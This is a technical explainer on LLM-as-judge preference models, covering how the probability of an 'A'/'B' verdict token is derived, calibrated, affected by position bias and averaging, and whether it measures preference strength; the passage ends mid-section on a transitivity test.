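# Generative preference models and the judgment-token probability as a measure of preference strength

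## Pairwise preference labels, token probabilities and calibration

A generative preference model is a language model that compares two responses to the same prompt and names the better one with a single token, usually "A" or "B". Developers use such models instead of human raters to evaluate chatbots and to produce training data for them. Like any language model, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and researchers often treat the probability of the token it chooses as a measure of how much better the winning response is.

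Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue? Explain it to a ten-year-old." Response A explains in three short sentences that sunlight is a mix of colours, that air scatters the blue part most, and that blue light therefore reaches the eye from all over the sky. Response B has the same content at twice the length and uses "wavelength" and "Rayleigh scattering" without defining them. A language model acting as judge answers "A" with probability 0.73.

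A judgment-token probability of 0.73 for response A can be read in three ways. The most obvious is that A is somewhat better than B. It could also be the chance that the verdict is right, which describes the judge's reliability rather than the difference in quality between the responses, or a forecast that 73 of every 100 readers would choose A. These readings can differ. If B were a copy of A with one misspelled word, nearly everyone would pick A, but hardly anyone would call it much better. Telling the readings apart takes some background on where preference labels come from, how a model produces a probability, and how that probability can be checked.

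### Why the labels are comparisons

Alignment training, which turns a raw text predictor into a helpful and safe assistant, needs a signal of which outputs are good. Nobody knows how to write that signal as a formula, so developers collect judgments instead. The basic reason for collecting them on pairs of outputs, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

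People also give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and trained a program to act in the way people preferred. They also tested how well a program learns from each kind of signal, using computer-generated labels. On the robot tasks, fitting comparisons worked much better than fitting the true numerical scores, probably because the scores varied so much in scale. On Atari, where the researchers had clipped the scores to little more than their sign, neither was consistently better.

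Pairwise comparisons are easy to collect partly because they record so little. As Lambert points out, the chosen response is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong. Most models that learn from preference data are also trained without information about how much better the chosen response was. For its early Claude models, Anthropic collected preferences on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, but kept only the direction for training. Meta's Llama 2 did use the size of the difference. If annotators gave the winner a 5 and the loser a 2, the training objective required a margin of 3 between them. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

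### From logits to a probability

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the same formula for classifiers, with categories in place of tokens.

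Suppose the judge's logits are 5 for "A", 4 for "B" and 1 for "The", and the logits for all other tokens are low enough to ignore. The exponentials are 148.4, 54.6 and 2.7, which give probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. If we count only the two verdict tokens, "A" and "B", the probability of "A" is 148.4 / (148.4 + 54.6) = 0.73.

Adding 10 to all the logits would change nothing, because the extra factor cancels in the division. Only differences matter, and with two tokens the formula shrinks to

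p(A) = σ(z_A − z_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function. Its inverse, the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)), recovers the difference between the two logits. A probability of 0.73 corresponds to a difference of about 1. The relationship is nonlinear, so going from 0.98 to 0.99 takes about the same change in the logit difference as going from 0.50 to 0.67.

Many evaluations keep only the letter the judge prefers and discard its probability. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of whether judges favour their own writing, compares the judge's probabilities for "A" and "B" on each instruction and counts the higher one as the winner. A verdict at 0.51 therefore counts as much as one at 0.99. The paper defends this as an approximation that loses little information when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, which implies that it loses the most on close calls.

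### Scalar reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

The conventional reward model has no verdict token. Engineers take a language model, put a small linear layer on top of its final layer, and get one number out, the reward, for a prompt and a single response. To train this on comparisons they need a rule that links two rewards to one human choice. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general:

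P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. A response that leads by one point has a 0.73 chance of winning, which rises to 0.88 for a two-point lead and 0.95 for a three-point lead. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. A 0.73 chance of winning corresponds to an Elo lead of roughly 173 points.

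Training adjusts the model to make the observed choices likely. For each labelled pair, the loss is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the reward of the winner and r_l that of the loser. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the winner one point higher, 0.69 if it scores the two equally, and 1.31 if it scores the loser one point higher. The loss never quite reaches zero, so widening a gap that already favours the winner always reduces it further. Christiano and colleagues capped the predicted probabilities at 0.95 by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random. They reasoned that people make mistakes at some constant rate, however obvious the choice.

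The scores have no zero point. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A reward of 4.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and comparing responses to the same prompt gives no basis for ranking it against a 3.1 on a different prompt.

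In this formula, a probability can be read as a preference strength because the model assumes that a larger score gap gives a higher chance of winning. The probability also depends on a free parameter. *MixDPO* (2026) writes the rule as P = σ(β Δr), where Δr is the reward difference and β sets how sharply choices respond to it. A probability of 0.73 fits a gap of 1 with β = 1 and a gap of 10 with β = 0.1 equally well. Existing methods typically fix one β for all examples, which assumes that every annotator is equally decisive on every prompt.

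Treating a generative judge's probability as a measure of preference strength requires a further assumption, that the logit of the letter "A" acts as a score for the quality of response A. The probability, σ(z_A − z_B), has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, but a softmax over any two tokens has this form, so the algebra doesn't show that the logits are quality scores. Training may make them behave that way, but whether it does has to be measured.

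Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the response-writing model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. It uses β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) as the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives response y to prompt x and π_ref(y|x) is the probability a frozen reference model gives it. Training therefore raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

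### Scoring one response or comparing two

In pointwise grading, the judge scores one response at a time, while in pairwise comparison it is given two responses and picks one. A scalar reward model learns from pairs but grades pointwise, scoring each response separately even during training.

Pointwise grading makes preferences consistent. If A scores one point above B and B scores one point above C, then A scores two points above C, and the Bradley–Terry probability for A over C must be 0.88. A pairwise judge makes three separate comparisons, so it can choose A over B, B over C and C over A. But it can also detect things that are only apparent when the responses are side by side, for instance that the two explanations of the blue sky are the same apart from the jargon.

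It is unclear whether seeing both responses makes a model more accurate. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a pointwise and a pairwise scalar model from the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The pointwise model agreed with the human label on 69.4% of creative-writing pairs, 84.8% of maths pairs and 69.4% of coding pairs, and the pairwise model on 69.2%, 84.6% and 69.6%. The models were small by today's standards and the datasets were the researchers' own, so the similar accuracy may not hold in other settings.

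Whether a model judges one response or two is separate from whether it outputs a scalar or a token. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) uses a generative model pointwise. The model writes out its thoughts about a single response, and the probability of the token "Yes" becomes that response's score. The paper also calls this a generative preference model, but its "Yes" probability is not interchangeable with the 0.73 in the sky example, which applies to a pair of responses.

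### Calibration

Of the possible readings of 0.73, the chance of being right is the easiest to test. The test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo and colleagues give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, a perfectly calibrated model satisfies

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

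For a judge with two possible verdicts, the confidence is the larger of the two probabilities, so it ranges from 0.5 to 1. A verdict is "correct" if it agrees with some reference, such as a human label or a known right answer, and a judge can be well calibrated against one reference and badly calibrated against another. Calibration is a property of a set of verdicts, because the outcome of a single verdict at 0.73 can't show whether 0.73 was the right confidence.

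Since few verdicts share the same confidence, researchers sort them into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 0.9, and compute the accuracy within each. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many verdicts each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent very few of them.

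Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number. It takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the verdicts:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m and n is the total. *VOLTA* (2026), a recent paper on calibrated deep learning, credits Guo and colleagues with popularising both tools for modern neural networks. Their main finding was that a 110-layer image classifier from the mid-2010s was more accurate than a 5-layer one from the 1990s, but much more overconfident.

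The Brier score does not require bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that a verdict is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports it alongside ECE and the log loss (the average of −log of the probability given to the true answer) to make sure that its findings do not depend on the choice of metric.

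If ten verdicts each have a confidence of 0.8 and eight are right, accuracy equals confidence and the gap is zero. Each right verdict adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.8² = 0.64, so the score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. If the confidence is 0.99 and eight are still right, the gap is 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19. Each right verdict now adds only 0.0001, but each wrong one adds 0.98, and the score rises to 0.196.

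| Ten verdicts at | Right | Calibration gap | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8 | 0.00 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 8 | 0.19 | 0.196 | 0.93 |

Pooled into one set of twenty, the verdicts have an ECE of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095. The two batches are equally accurate, so an evaluation that kept only the letters would score them the same. But the log-odds are 1.4 in the first batch and 4.6 in the second, so anyone reading them as preference strength would conclude that the winners in the second batch won by more than three times as much.

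A low ECE is not enough to make a probability useful. A judge that assigns 0.8 to every verdict and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its probabilities can't be used to choose which verdicts to double-check. Suppose another judge assigns nearly 1 to five verdicts, all of them right, and 0.6 to five more, three of them right. It has the same accuracy and an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is better (0.12 instead of 0.16) because it assigns lower probabilities to the less reliable verdicts.

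Ten verdicts are a small sample. A perfectly calibrated judge giving ten verdicts at 0.8 would get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, and the gap between its accuracy and 0.8 would average about 0.10 by chance alone. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so this noise does not cancel across bins, and bins with few verdicts make a well-calibrated judge look worse than it is. Two errors in ten at 0.99 are much harder to attribute to chance, because a judge that was right 99% of the time would make two or more errors in only about four batches out of a thousand.

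## How a comparison becomes a one-token prediction

In the blue-sky example, the judge's logits of 5 for "A" and 4 for "B" gave "A" a probability of 0.73. To get such logits from a real model, we need a prompt whose next token has to be the verdict. The result can depend on the prompt's wording, where a program reads the logits, and the order of the two responses.

### Filling the template

A language model only continues text, so a developer has to write the comparison as a text that a verdict would complete. Developers usually use a template, a fixed prompt with gaps for the instruction and the two responses. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) train a generative preference model with a short template. It introduces two responses to a user input, lists quality, relevance and clarity as the criteria, and includes an instruction to answer "A" if the first response is better and "B"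 if the second is. A program fills the gaps, and the model predicts the next token.

Many longer templates are based on MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark of 80 two-turn questions with human votes on the answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) adapts its prompts. The adapted prompts list more criteria, mark where each answer starts and ends, and tell the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) also starts from the MT-Bench prompt and has the judge put its chosen letter in double square brackets. For the sky example, the filled template would contain the instructions, the child's question, the short answer labeled A, the long answer labeled B, and perhaps a closing line such as "The better answer is".

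That closing line matters because the text has to stop exactly where the letter belongs. Chat models often open with words like "Both responses explain", and the probabilities at that point are for the first word of that sentence, not for the label. Developers who run the model themselves can write the start of its reply and read the next token, as Wang, Zhang and Choi did with their smaller judges when they asked for a verdict without reasoning. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *IPO* that it was essential to steer models into starting with the label, especially small models, whose output depends heavily on how the prompt is phrased.

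If the judge writes other text before its verdict, the program has to find the verdict token. Wang, Zhang and Choi looked for the format that the prompt prescribed. If the prompt prescribed none, they took the last position at which the allowed verdict tokens together had more than half of the probability. If no position qualified, they counted the comparison as a tie. Their small judges often left out the brackets around the verdict, so they removed the brackets from those judges' prompts.

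### Reading and rescaling

At the verdict position, the softmax gives the two letters probabilities p_A and p_B. These add up to less than 1, because other tokens get some probability too. Dividing each by their sum gives the judgment-token probability, p = p_A / (p_A + p_B). The softmax denominator is the same for both letters and cancels, so the log-odds are

log(p / (1 − p)) = log p_A − log p_B = z_A − z_B

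The middle expression is useful because commercial interfaces that expose any of these values usually return log-probabilities rather than logits. In the sky example, the log-probabilities would be −0.33 for "A" and −1.33 for "B", and subtracting the second from the first gives the logit difference of 1.

Garg and colleagues apply the same rescaling to "Yes" and "No" in pointwise grading. In one example, they show the model a programming task and ask whether the code is correct. The probability of "Yes" is 0.67 for a working function that computes Fibonacci numbers and 0.35 for a faulty one. Each probability comes from a separate query, and the function with the higher probability is preferred.

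The probability also depends on the temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. Wang, Zhang and Choi read their probabilities at temperature 1, which leaves the logits unchanged. At temperature 0.5, the sky judge's log-odds would double from 1 to 2 and its probability would rise from 0.73 to 0.88, but its verdict would stay the same.

If an interface doesn't show the probabilities, Mahan and colleagues mention that a developer can ask the model the same question many times and count how often it answers with each letter. The fraction of answers that give a letter estimates that letter's probability, with sampling noise. With 32 samples and a true probability of 0.73, the standard error is about 0.08, so this method can distinguish 0.73 from 0.95 but not from 0.80.

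### Stray tokens, split labels and favoured letters

Rescaling hides how much probability the two letters originally had. A judge with 0.0072 on "A", 0.0027 on "B" and 0.99 on "The" also gets a rescaled value of 0.73, even though its most likely output is a sentence rather than a letter. Reporting p_A + p_B next to the rescaled value would show this.

Another difficulty is that hosted models may not expose the probability of every token. Wang, Zhang and Choi could get only the 20 most likely tokens at each position from OpenAI's interface. When GPT-4o graded responses from 1 to 99 without reasoning first, the score tokens among those 20 had an average total probability of only 0.88 on one benchmark and 0.90 on the other. A comparison between two responses needs only two letters, but when the model strongly prefers one, the other letter may not be among the 20. Its probability is then at most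 that of the last token on the list, which gives only a lower bound on the log-odds of the preferred letter.

Many tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, also have separate tokens for "A" and for "A" with a space in front, so one label's probability can be split between them. Suppose a judge assigns these two tokens probabilities of 0.40 and 0.32, and the corresponding forms of "B" 0.25 and 0.02. Adding up the variants gives "A" a probability of 0.72 / 0.99 = 0.73, while reading only the forms without a space gives 0.40 / 0.65 = 0.62. Single-letter labels avoid most of the complications of longer ones. "Response A" and "Response B", for example, begin with the same token, so the program has to read the logits one step later, at the letter. If the labels were the names of the competing systems, each label's probability would be the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each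 given the tokens before it.

A letter can also have a higher logit whatever the responses contain. The clearest evidence that labels carry such a bias comes from numeric labels. Wang, Zhang and Choi report that on the scale from 1 to 99, this time with reasoning first, GPT-4o gave an average probability of 0.036 to each multiple of 5 and 0.002 to each number adjacent to a multiple of 5. Quality is unlikely to cluster at multiples of 5. A ratio of 18 between two labels is a difference of 2.9 in log-odds, enough to turn an even comparison into 0.95. There is no evidence that "A" and "B" differ by nearly that much, and the difference probably varies from judge to judge.

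Giving the judge the same response twice is a quick check for bias, because any nonzero log-odds must then come from the prompt. This check can't separate the effect of the letter from the effect of the position, since "A" normally labels the response shown first. Separating them requires extra queries in which the first response is labeled "B".

### Position bias and the swapped query

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of its position in the prompt. The standard test is to swap the two responses and ask again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the effect at up to 10 or 15 percentage points, but *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger bias in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which chose the first response in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs in one dataset.

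The bias can also favour the second position. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. Claude-Haiku-4.5 showed a position effect in 908 comparisons when the candidates were swapped. It chose the second position both times in 794 of these and the first position both times in one. GPT-4o-mini had 329 such comparisons, 273 of them favouring the second position. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, with 68 favouring the second position and 38 the first. The bias differs in both strength and direction between judges, so no single correction fits all of them.

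A judge's preference can depend on the order of the responses even when the prompt tells it to ignore that order. Wang, Zhang and Choi used MT-Bench style prompts with this instruction, yet Llama-3.1-8B's judgments in the two orders were still nearly four times as far apart as GPT-4o's when both models answered with only a choice between two options.

The sky judge's 0.73 is therefore ambiguous after a single query. The log-odds of 1 could reflect an advantage of 1 for the short answer and no position bias, in which case the short answer would still get 0.73 in second place. They could equally combine an advantage of 1 for the *long* answer with a bonus of 2 for whichever answer comes first, in which case moving the short answer to second place would lower its probability to 0.05.

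After the swap, the short answer's probability is the probability of "B", because the letters stay with the positions. Developers commonly average a response's probabilities from the two orders, which gives the order-averaged probability. *GRAM* compares each new response with a reference response in both orders and uses the new response's order-averaged probability of winning as the reward.

### What averaging does to the strength

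Whether that mean is a good measure of preference strength depends on how position enters the judgment. The simplest model adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Let s be the short answer's advantage apart from position and b the bonus for standing first, which is negative for a judge that favours the second response. The short answer's log-odds are then

shown first: s + b

shown second: s − b

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this model for each judge separately and traces it to Davidson and Beaver's 1977 work on order effects in paired comparisons. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders removes the bonus, since ((s + b) + (s − b)) / 2 = s, and half their difference gives b.

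Averaging the probabilities understates the preference when there is position bias. Suppose the short answer has an advantage of s = 2 and the position bias is b = 3. Its log-odds are 5 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, so its probabilities are 0.993 and 0.269. Their mean is 0.631, whereas an advantage of 2 without position bias gives a probability of 0.881.

The reason is that the logistic curve flattens near 0 and 1. Moving from 2 to 5 in log-odds raises the probability by only 0.11, because there is little room left at the top, while moving from 2 to −1 lowers it by 0.61. With some algebra, the log-odds of the averaged probability come out as

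s − log((1 + e^s cosh b) / (e^s + cosh b))

Here cosh b = (e^b + e^(−b)) / 2, which equals 1 when b is zero and grows as b moves away from zero. For a positive s and any nonzero b, the fraction is greater than 1, so the correction shrinks the log-odds but never takes them past zero. Under this model, averaging the probabilities picks the same winner as averaging the log-odds but understates the size of the win. The table shows by how much for s = 2.

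| Position bonus b | Shown first | Shown second | Mean probability | Log-odds of that mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.842 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.741 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.269 | 0.631 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.119 | 0.558 | 0.23 |

Liu and colleagues show that for close comparisons, where s is near 0, averaging multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − D². Here D = tanh(b/2) is the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good responses minus the probability that it picks the second. If those probabilities are 90% and 10%, D is 0.8 and averaging reduces the log-odds to about 36% of their original value.

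They also looked for this shrinkage in real verdicts. Their data recorded only which response won, not token probabilities, but the algebra is the same for win rates. They estimated each judge's sensitivity, which is how strongly its log-odds respond to a difference in quality, first from order-averaged verdicts and then with a separate term for position. Among 15 judges on one dataset, the median ratio of the first estimate to the second was 0.93, so averaging lowered the estimate only slightly for most judges. The ratio was 0.71 for gemma-3n-E4B and 0.54 for Llama-4-Scout. An analyst who saw only the averaged verdicts would conclude that Llama-4-Scout barely responds to differences in quality, when much of that apparent weakness comes from its position bias.

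The order-averaged probability is still a valid measure of how often this judge would choose the response if a coin flip decided the order. Cai and colleagues distinguish it from the position-debiased probability σ(s), and point out that for a judge with position bias, the averaged probability generally doesn't fit a Bradley–Terry model, even if the judge's underlying preferences do.

A constant b is an assumption, and the literature gives reasons to doubt it. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that sensitivity to order varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports that position bias is most pronounced when the two responses are close in quality. A constant b would also produce that pattern, because the same bonus flips close verdicts but not lopsided ones, so the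 pattern alone doesn't show that b varies.

If every pair is judged in both orders, b can differ from pair to pair without harm. But within each pair, appearing first must help the short answer exactly as much as it would help the long one. Two readings per pair aren't enough to test this, because some values of the two unknowns will always fit both readings.

Averaging log-odds also has a weakness. If the probabilities are 0.9999 and 0.2, averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.98, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.60. Nearly all of that gap comes from how close 0.9999 is to 1, which may reflect the model's training more than the responses. Averaging probabilities is less sensitive to such extremes, which is a reasonable argument for it when only the winner matters.

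### Why discarding the probabilities produces ties

Many evaluations record only the letter the judge outputs in each order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the usual rule, which accepts a verdict if the judge picks the same answer in both orders and records a tie otherwise. Under the constant-bonus model, the judge picks the same answer twice only if the advantage s is larger than the bonus b in absolute value. With b = 3, every pair whose debiased probability is between 0.05 and 0.95 becomes a tie. In the example with s = 2, the judge outputs "A" both times, so the evaluation records no preference. The probabilities still favour the short answer, because 0.993 is further above 0.5 than 0.269 is below it.

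Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how useful such information is. They used four models from 2024 as judges: GPT-4o and three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B. The test pairs came from RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs with a known better response, and from MT-Bench, where they computed accuracy on the 1,132 pairs where the human voters agreed. A judge earned 1 point for picking the right response, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for picking the wrong response.

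Each judge worked in three formats: grading responses one at a time from 1 to 9, grading both in one prompt, and naming the better one. The researchers then extracted a preference using either the mode, which is the most likely token, or the mean, which is the average of the options' values weighted by their probabilities. If a judge assigns a response probabilities of 0.4 for a grade of 7, 0.35 for 8 and 0.25 for 9, the mode is 7 and the mean is 7.85.

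The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases. The cases cover the four judges and three formats, with and without written reasoning, on four RewardBench categories and MT-Bench. They overlap heavily, so they are far from 120 independent tests. In the two formats that show both responses together, the researchers also combined the two response orders differently for the mean and the mode. They averaged the two orders' distributions before taking the mean, but took the mode in each order before combining the results.

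For a plain choice between two options, this timing explains the entire difference, because the most likely option and the mean always give the same winner once the two distributions are averaged. The percentages below are for that format, without reasoning before the verdict.

| Judge | RewardBench, mode | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, mode | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.7 | 90.5 | 85.6 | 85.9 |
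| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9 | 68.6 | 63.0 | 76.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.8 | 59.1 | 51.5 | 65.5 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 48.2 | 48.8 | 43.0 | 33.4 |

GPT-4o gains little from averaging first because its letter rarely depends on the order of the responses. Mistral-7B gains a lot. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, its accuracy rises from 51.5%, which is close to chance, to 81.7%, so its probabilities contain a fairly good preference that its letters alone don't show. Averaging first can change the result only where the two orders disagree. Those pairs had been scored as ties, which count as half correct, so a gain of 30 percentage points means that at least 60% of the pairs had been ties.

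Using the probabilities can lower a judge's score. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, Mistral-7B falls from 46.2% to 36.3%, and Prometheus-2-7B drops by almost 10 points on MT-Bench. A tie counts as half a point, which is more than a bad judge would average per pair if its actual preferences were scored. Removing position bias reveals those preferences, even when they are wrong.

Ties arise differently in pointwise grading, because two responses can get the same grade. On RewardBench without reasoning, comparing the most likely grades produced ties on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, comparing the mean grades earned 72% and 69% of the points, respectively. A finer scale hardly solves the problem when comparing the most likely grades. With 99 grades, GPT-4o's ties rose to 20% and Llama's fell only to 24%, probably in part because the most likely grade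 is so often a round number.

### Two, three or five options

A template can also allow a tie, or distinguish a slight advantage from a clear one. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared scales with two, three and five options, with each option written as a symbol. On the five-option scale, the symbols range from "much better" to "much worse" and have values from 2 to −2.

When the judge can also declare a tie, the log-odds of the verdict no longer equal a single logit difference, and the analyst has to decide how to count the tie's probability. Liu and colleagues count each tie in their recorded verdicts as half a win for each side. For a judge with probability 0.45 on "A", 0.35 on a tie and 0.20 on "B", the same rule gives "A" a strength of 0.45 + 0.175 = 0.625. Dropping the tie and rescaling the other two probabilities gives 0.45 / 0.65 = 0.69. Both rules are defensible, so a strength reported from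 a three-option judge is hard to interpret unless the report also states the rule used.

The three-option scale provides the cleanest test of when to combine the orders, because the researchers held everything else fixed. With chain of thought, Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.7% on RewardBench when they took the most likely option in each order and then combined the results. It scored 73.1% when they averaged the distributions first and then took the most likely option. Without chain of thought, which the same study found to narrow the distribution, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 66.1%. GPT-4o improved only from 88.1% to 88.4% with chain of thought. Once the distributions were averaged first, the choice of statistic hardly mattered, and using the mean instead of the most likely option gave Llama 73.2%.

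Picking a winner more often can increase squared error, which the study also reports. If the better response is certain, predicting 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25, while naming a winner gives 0 or 1. Replacing a tie with a firm verdict thus improves the expected squared error only if the verdict is right more than 75% of the time, while the threshold for improving accuracy is 50%. Llama's 16-point gain in accuracy accordingly came with a worse squared error, 0.265 instead of 0.240. Keeping the mean as a graded prediction avoided this increase, with a squared error of 0.222.

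Those squared errors are calculated from an adjusted prediction rather than the raw judgment-token probability. The study divides the mean by a term that grows with the spread of the distribution, which pulls uncertain predictions towards the middle. With two options, a probability of 0.73 becomes a prediction of about 0.62. The adjustment doesn't change which option wins, so it doesn't affect accuracy.

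Two options did best overall. With reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.2% on RewardBench with two options, 73.2% with three and 70.0% with five. Without reasoning, the drop was steeper, from 68.6% to 58.5%. GPT-4o was less affected. On MT-Bench without reasoning, its squared error against the average human vote was lower with five options (0.087) than with two (0.101), at almost the same accuracy. The extra options may help a strong judge express the strength of its preference in a way that two letters don't allow, but may mostly add opportunities for error when the judge is weak.

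More options also make position effects harder to cancel, because the options appear in some order in the prompt. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines this for judges that grade a single response by choosing from a list of scores with descriptions. Swapping two items is not enough for such a list, so the paper cancels the position effect by reordering the list across several queries, with every score appearing equally often in each position. This requires more queries per response.

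## Whether the probability measures strength, confidence or agreement among people

Combining the two orders can cancel position bias, but the resulting probability could still measure the judge's confidence, the share of people who would choose A, or preference strength. Some training methods assume that it measures strength.

### When one number can serve for all three

Under the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, strength, confidence and agreement each determine the other two. Suppose all readers share one quality scale and judge every pair with a random error of the same typical size. If A leads by 1.39 points on that scale, 80% of readers choose it, because σ(1.39) = 0.8. If the reference label is the choice of one reader picked at random, the verdict "A" also has an 80% chance of matching it. A bigger lead raises both percentages.

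The size of the readers' errors determines β, the sharpness parameter in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the same readers took more care and halved their errors, β would double and 94% of them would choose A, even though neither response had changed.

Suppose five independent readers each choose A with probability 0.8, and the reference label is their majority vote. The label is then "A" 94% of the time, so a judge that reports 0.8 correctly gives the probability that a single reader chooses A but is underconfident about the label.

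### Pairs that pull the readings apart

Nearly everyone rejects a copy with one misspelled word, despite the tiny gap in quality, because the noise in readers' judgments is unusually small. Whatever a reader thinks of the content applies to both versions and cancels in the comparison. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, allow for this when they train reward models on the labels of several annotators per pair. They treat each response's reward as a normal distribution across annotators, so the difference between two rewards has the standard deviation

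√(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B)

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two rewards and ρ is the correlation between them. With both standard deviations at 1 and an average gap of 0.3, 58% of annotators would choose A if the rewards were uncorrelated. If ρ were 0.99, as it might be when A and B are nearly identical, 98% would choose A. The log-odds are about twelve times as large in the second case, even though the average gap is the same.

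People can also be sharply divided. Suppose half the readers of the two blue-sky explanations strongly prefer the short one because a child can follow it, and the other half strongly prefer the long one because it uses the proper terms. A judge that predicted the readers' choices perfectly would report 0.5, even though no reader is indifferent.

A judge may also be unable to assess a pair. For example, one of two long proofs may contain an error that the judge can't find. If the probability measures the judge's confidence, it should be 0.5, even though every expert would choose the valid proof and the gap in quality is large.

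| Pair | People choosing A | Quality gap | Probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and a copy with one misspelled word | nearly all | tiny | near 1 |
| Short and long explanation, readers divided | half | large for each reader, zero on average | 0.5 |
| Valid and flawed proof, judge can't tell | all experts | large | 0.5 |
| Two equally good answers | half | none | 0.5 |

A developer can safely ignore a pair of equally good answers, but comparing the proofs requires a better judge, and choosing between the two explanations requires information about who is asking.

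### Testing for a single scale

One implication of the strength reading can be tested without human labels. If log-odds are differences between quality scores, they must add up along a chain of comparisons, as they do in pointwise grading. If A beats B with probability 0.8 and B beats C with probability 0.8, the two log-odds of 1.39 add up to 2.77, so A must beat C with probability 0.94.

If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.8, a quality scale with the logistic function predicts that A beats C with probability 0.94. A slightly different value doesn't rule out a quality scale, because the logistic function is only one way to turn gaps in quality into probabilities. Normally distributed noise, for example, gives 0.95. But under any rule by which a larger gap gives a higher probability, A must beat C with probability above 0.8, since its lead over C is larger than its lead over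 B. A value of 0.7 would still allow a ranking of the three responses, but the probabilities couldn't be treated as gaps on one scale. If C beats A, the preferences form a cycle, and no set of scores can match even the direction of all three.

Passing the test would not prove that the scale measures quality. A judge whose log-odds were proportional to the difference in word count would pass perfectly. A judge that passes perfectly would also still do so if all its log-odds were doubled, so the test can't determine the scale's unit either.

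In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistency in eight open-weight judges with at most 9 billion parameters. Each judge compared all pairs among 16 summaries for each of 100 news articles from SummEval, and all pairs among 6 replies for each of 60 conversations from the Topical-Chat dataset. The researchers averaged the probabilities over the two presentation orders and fitted Bradley–Terry scores in two ways. The "soft" fit used the probabilities, while the "hard" fit used only which response had a probability above 0.5. If the probabilities came from a single Bradley–Terry scale, both fits would produce the same ranking.

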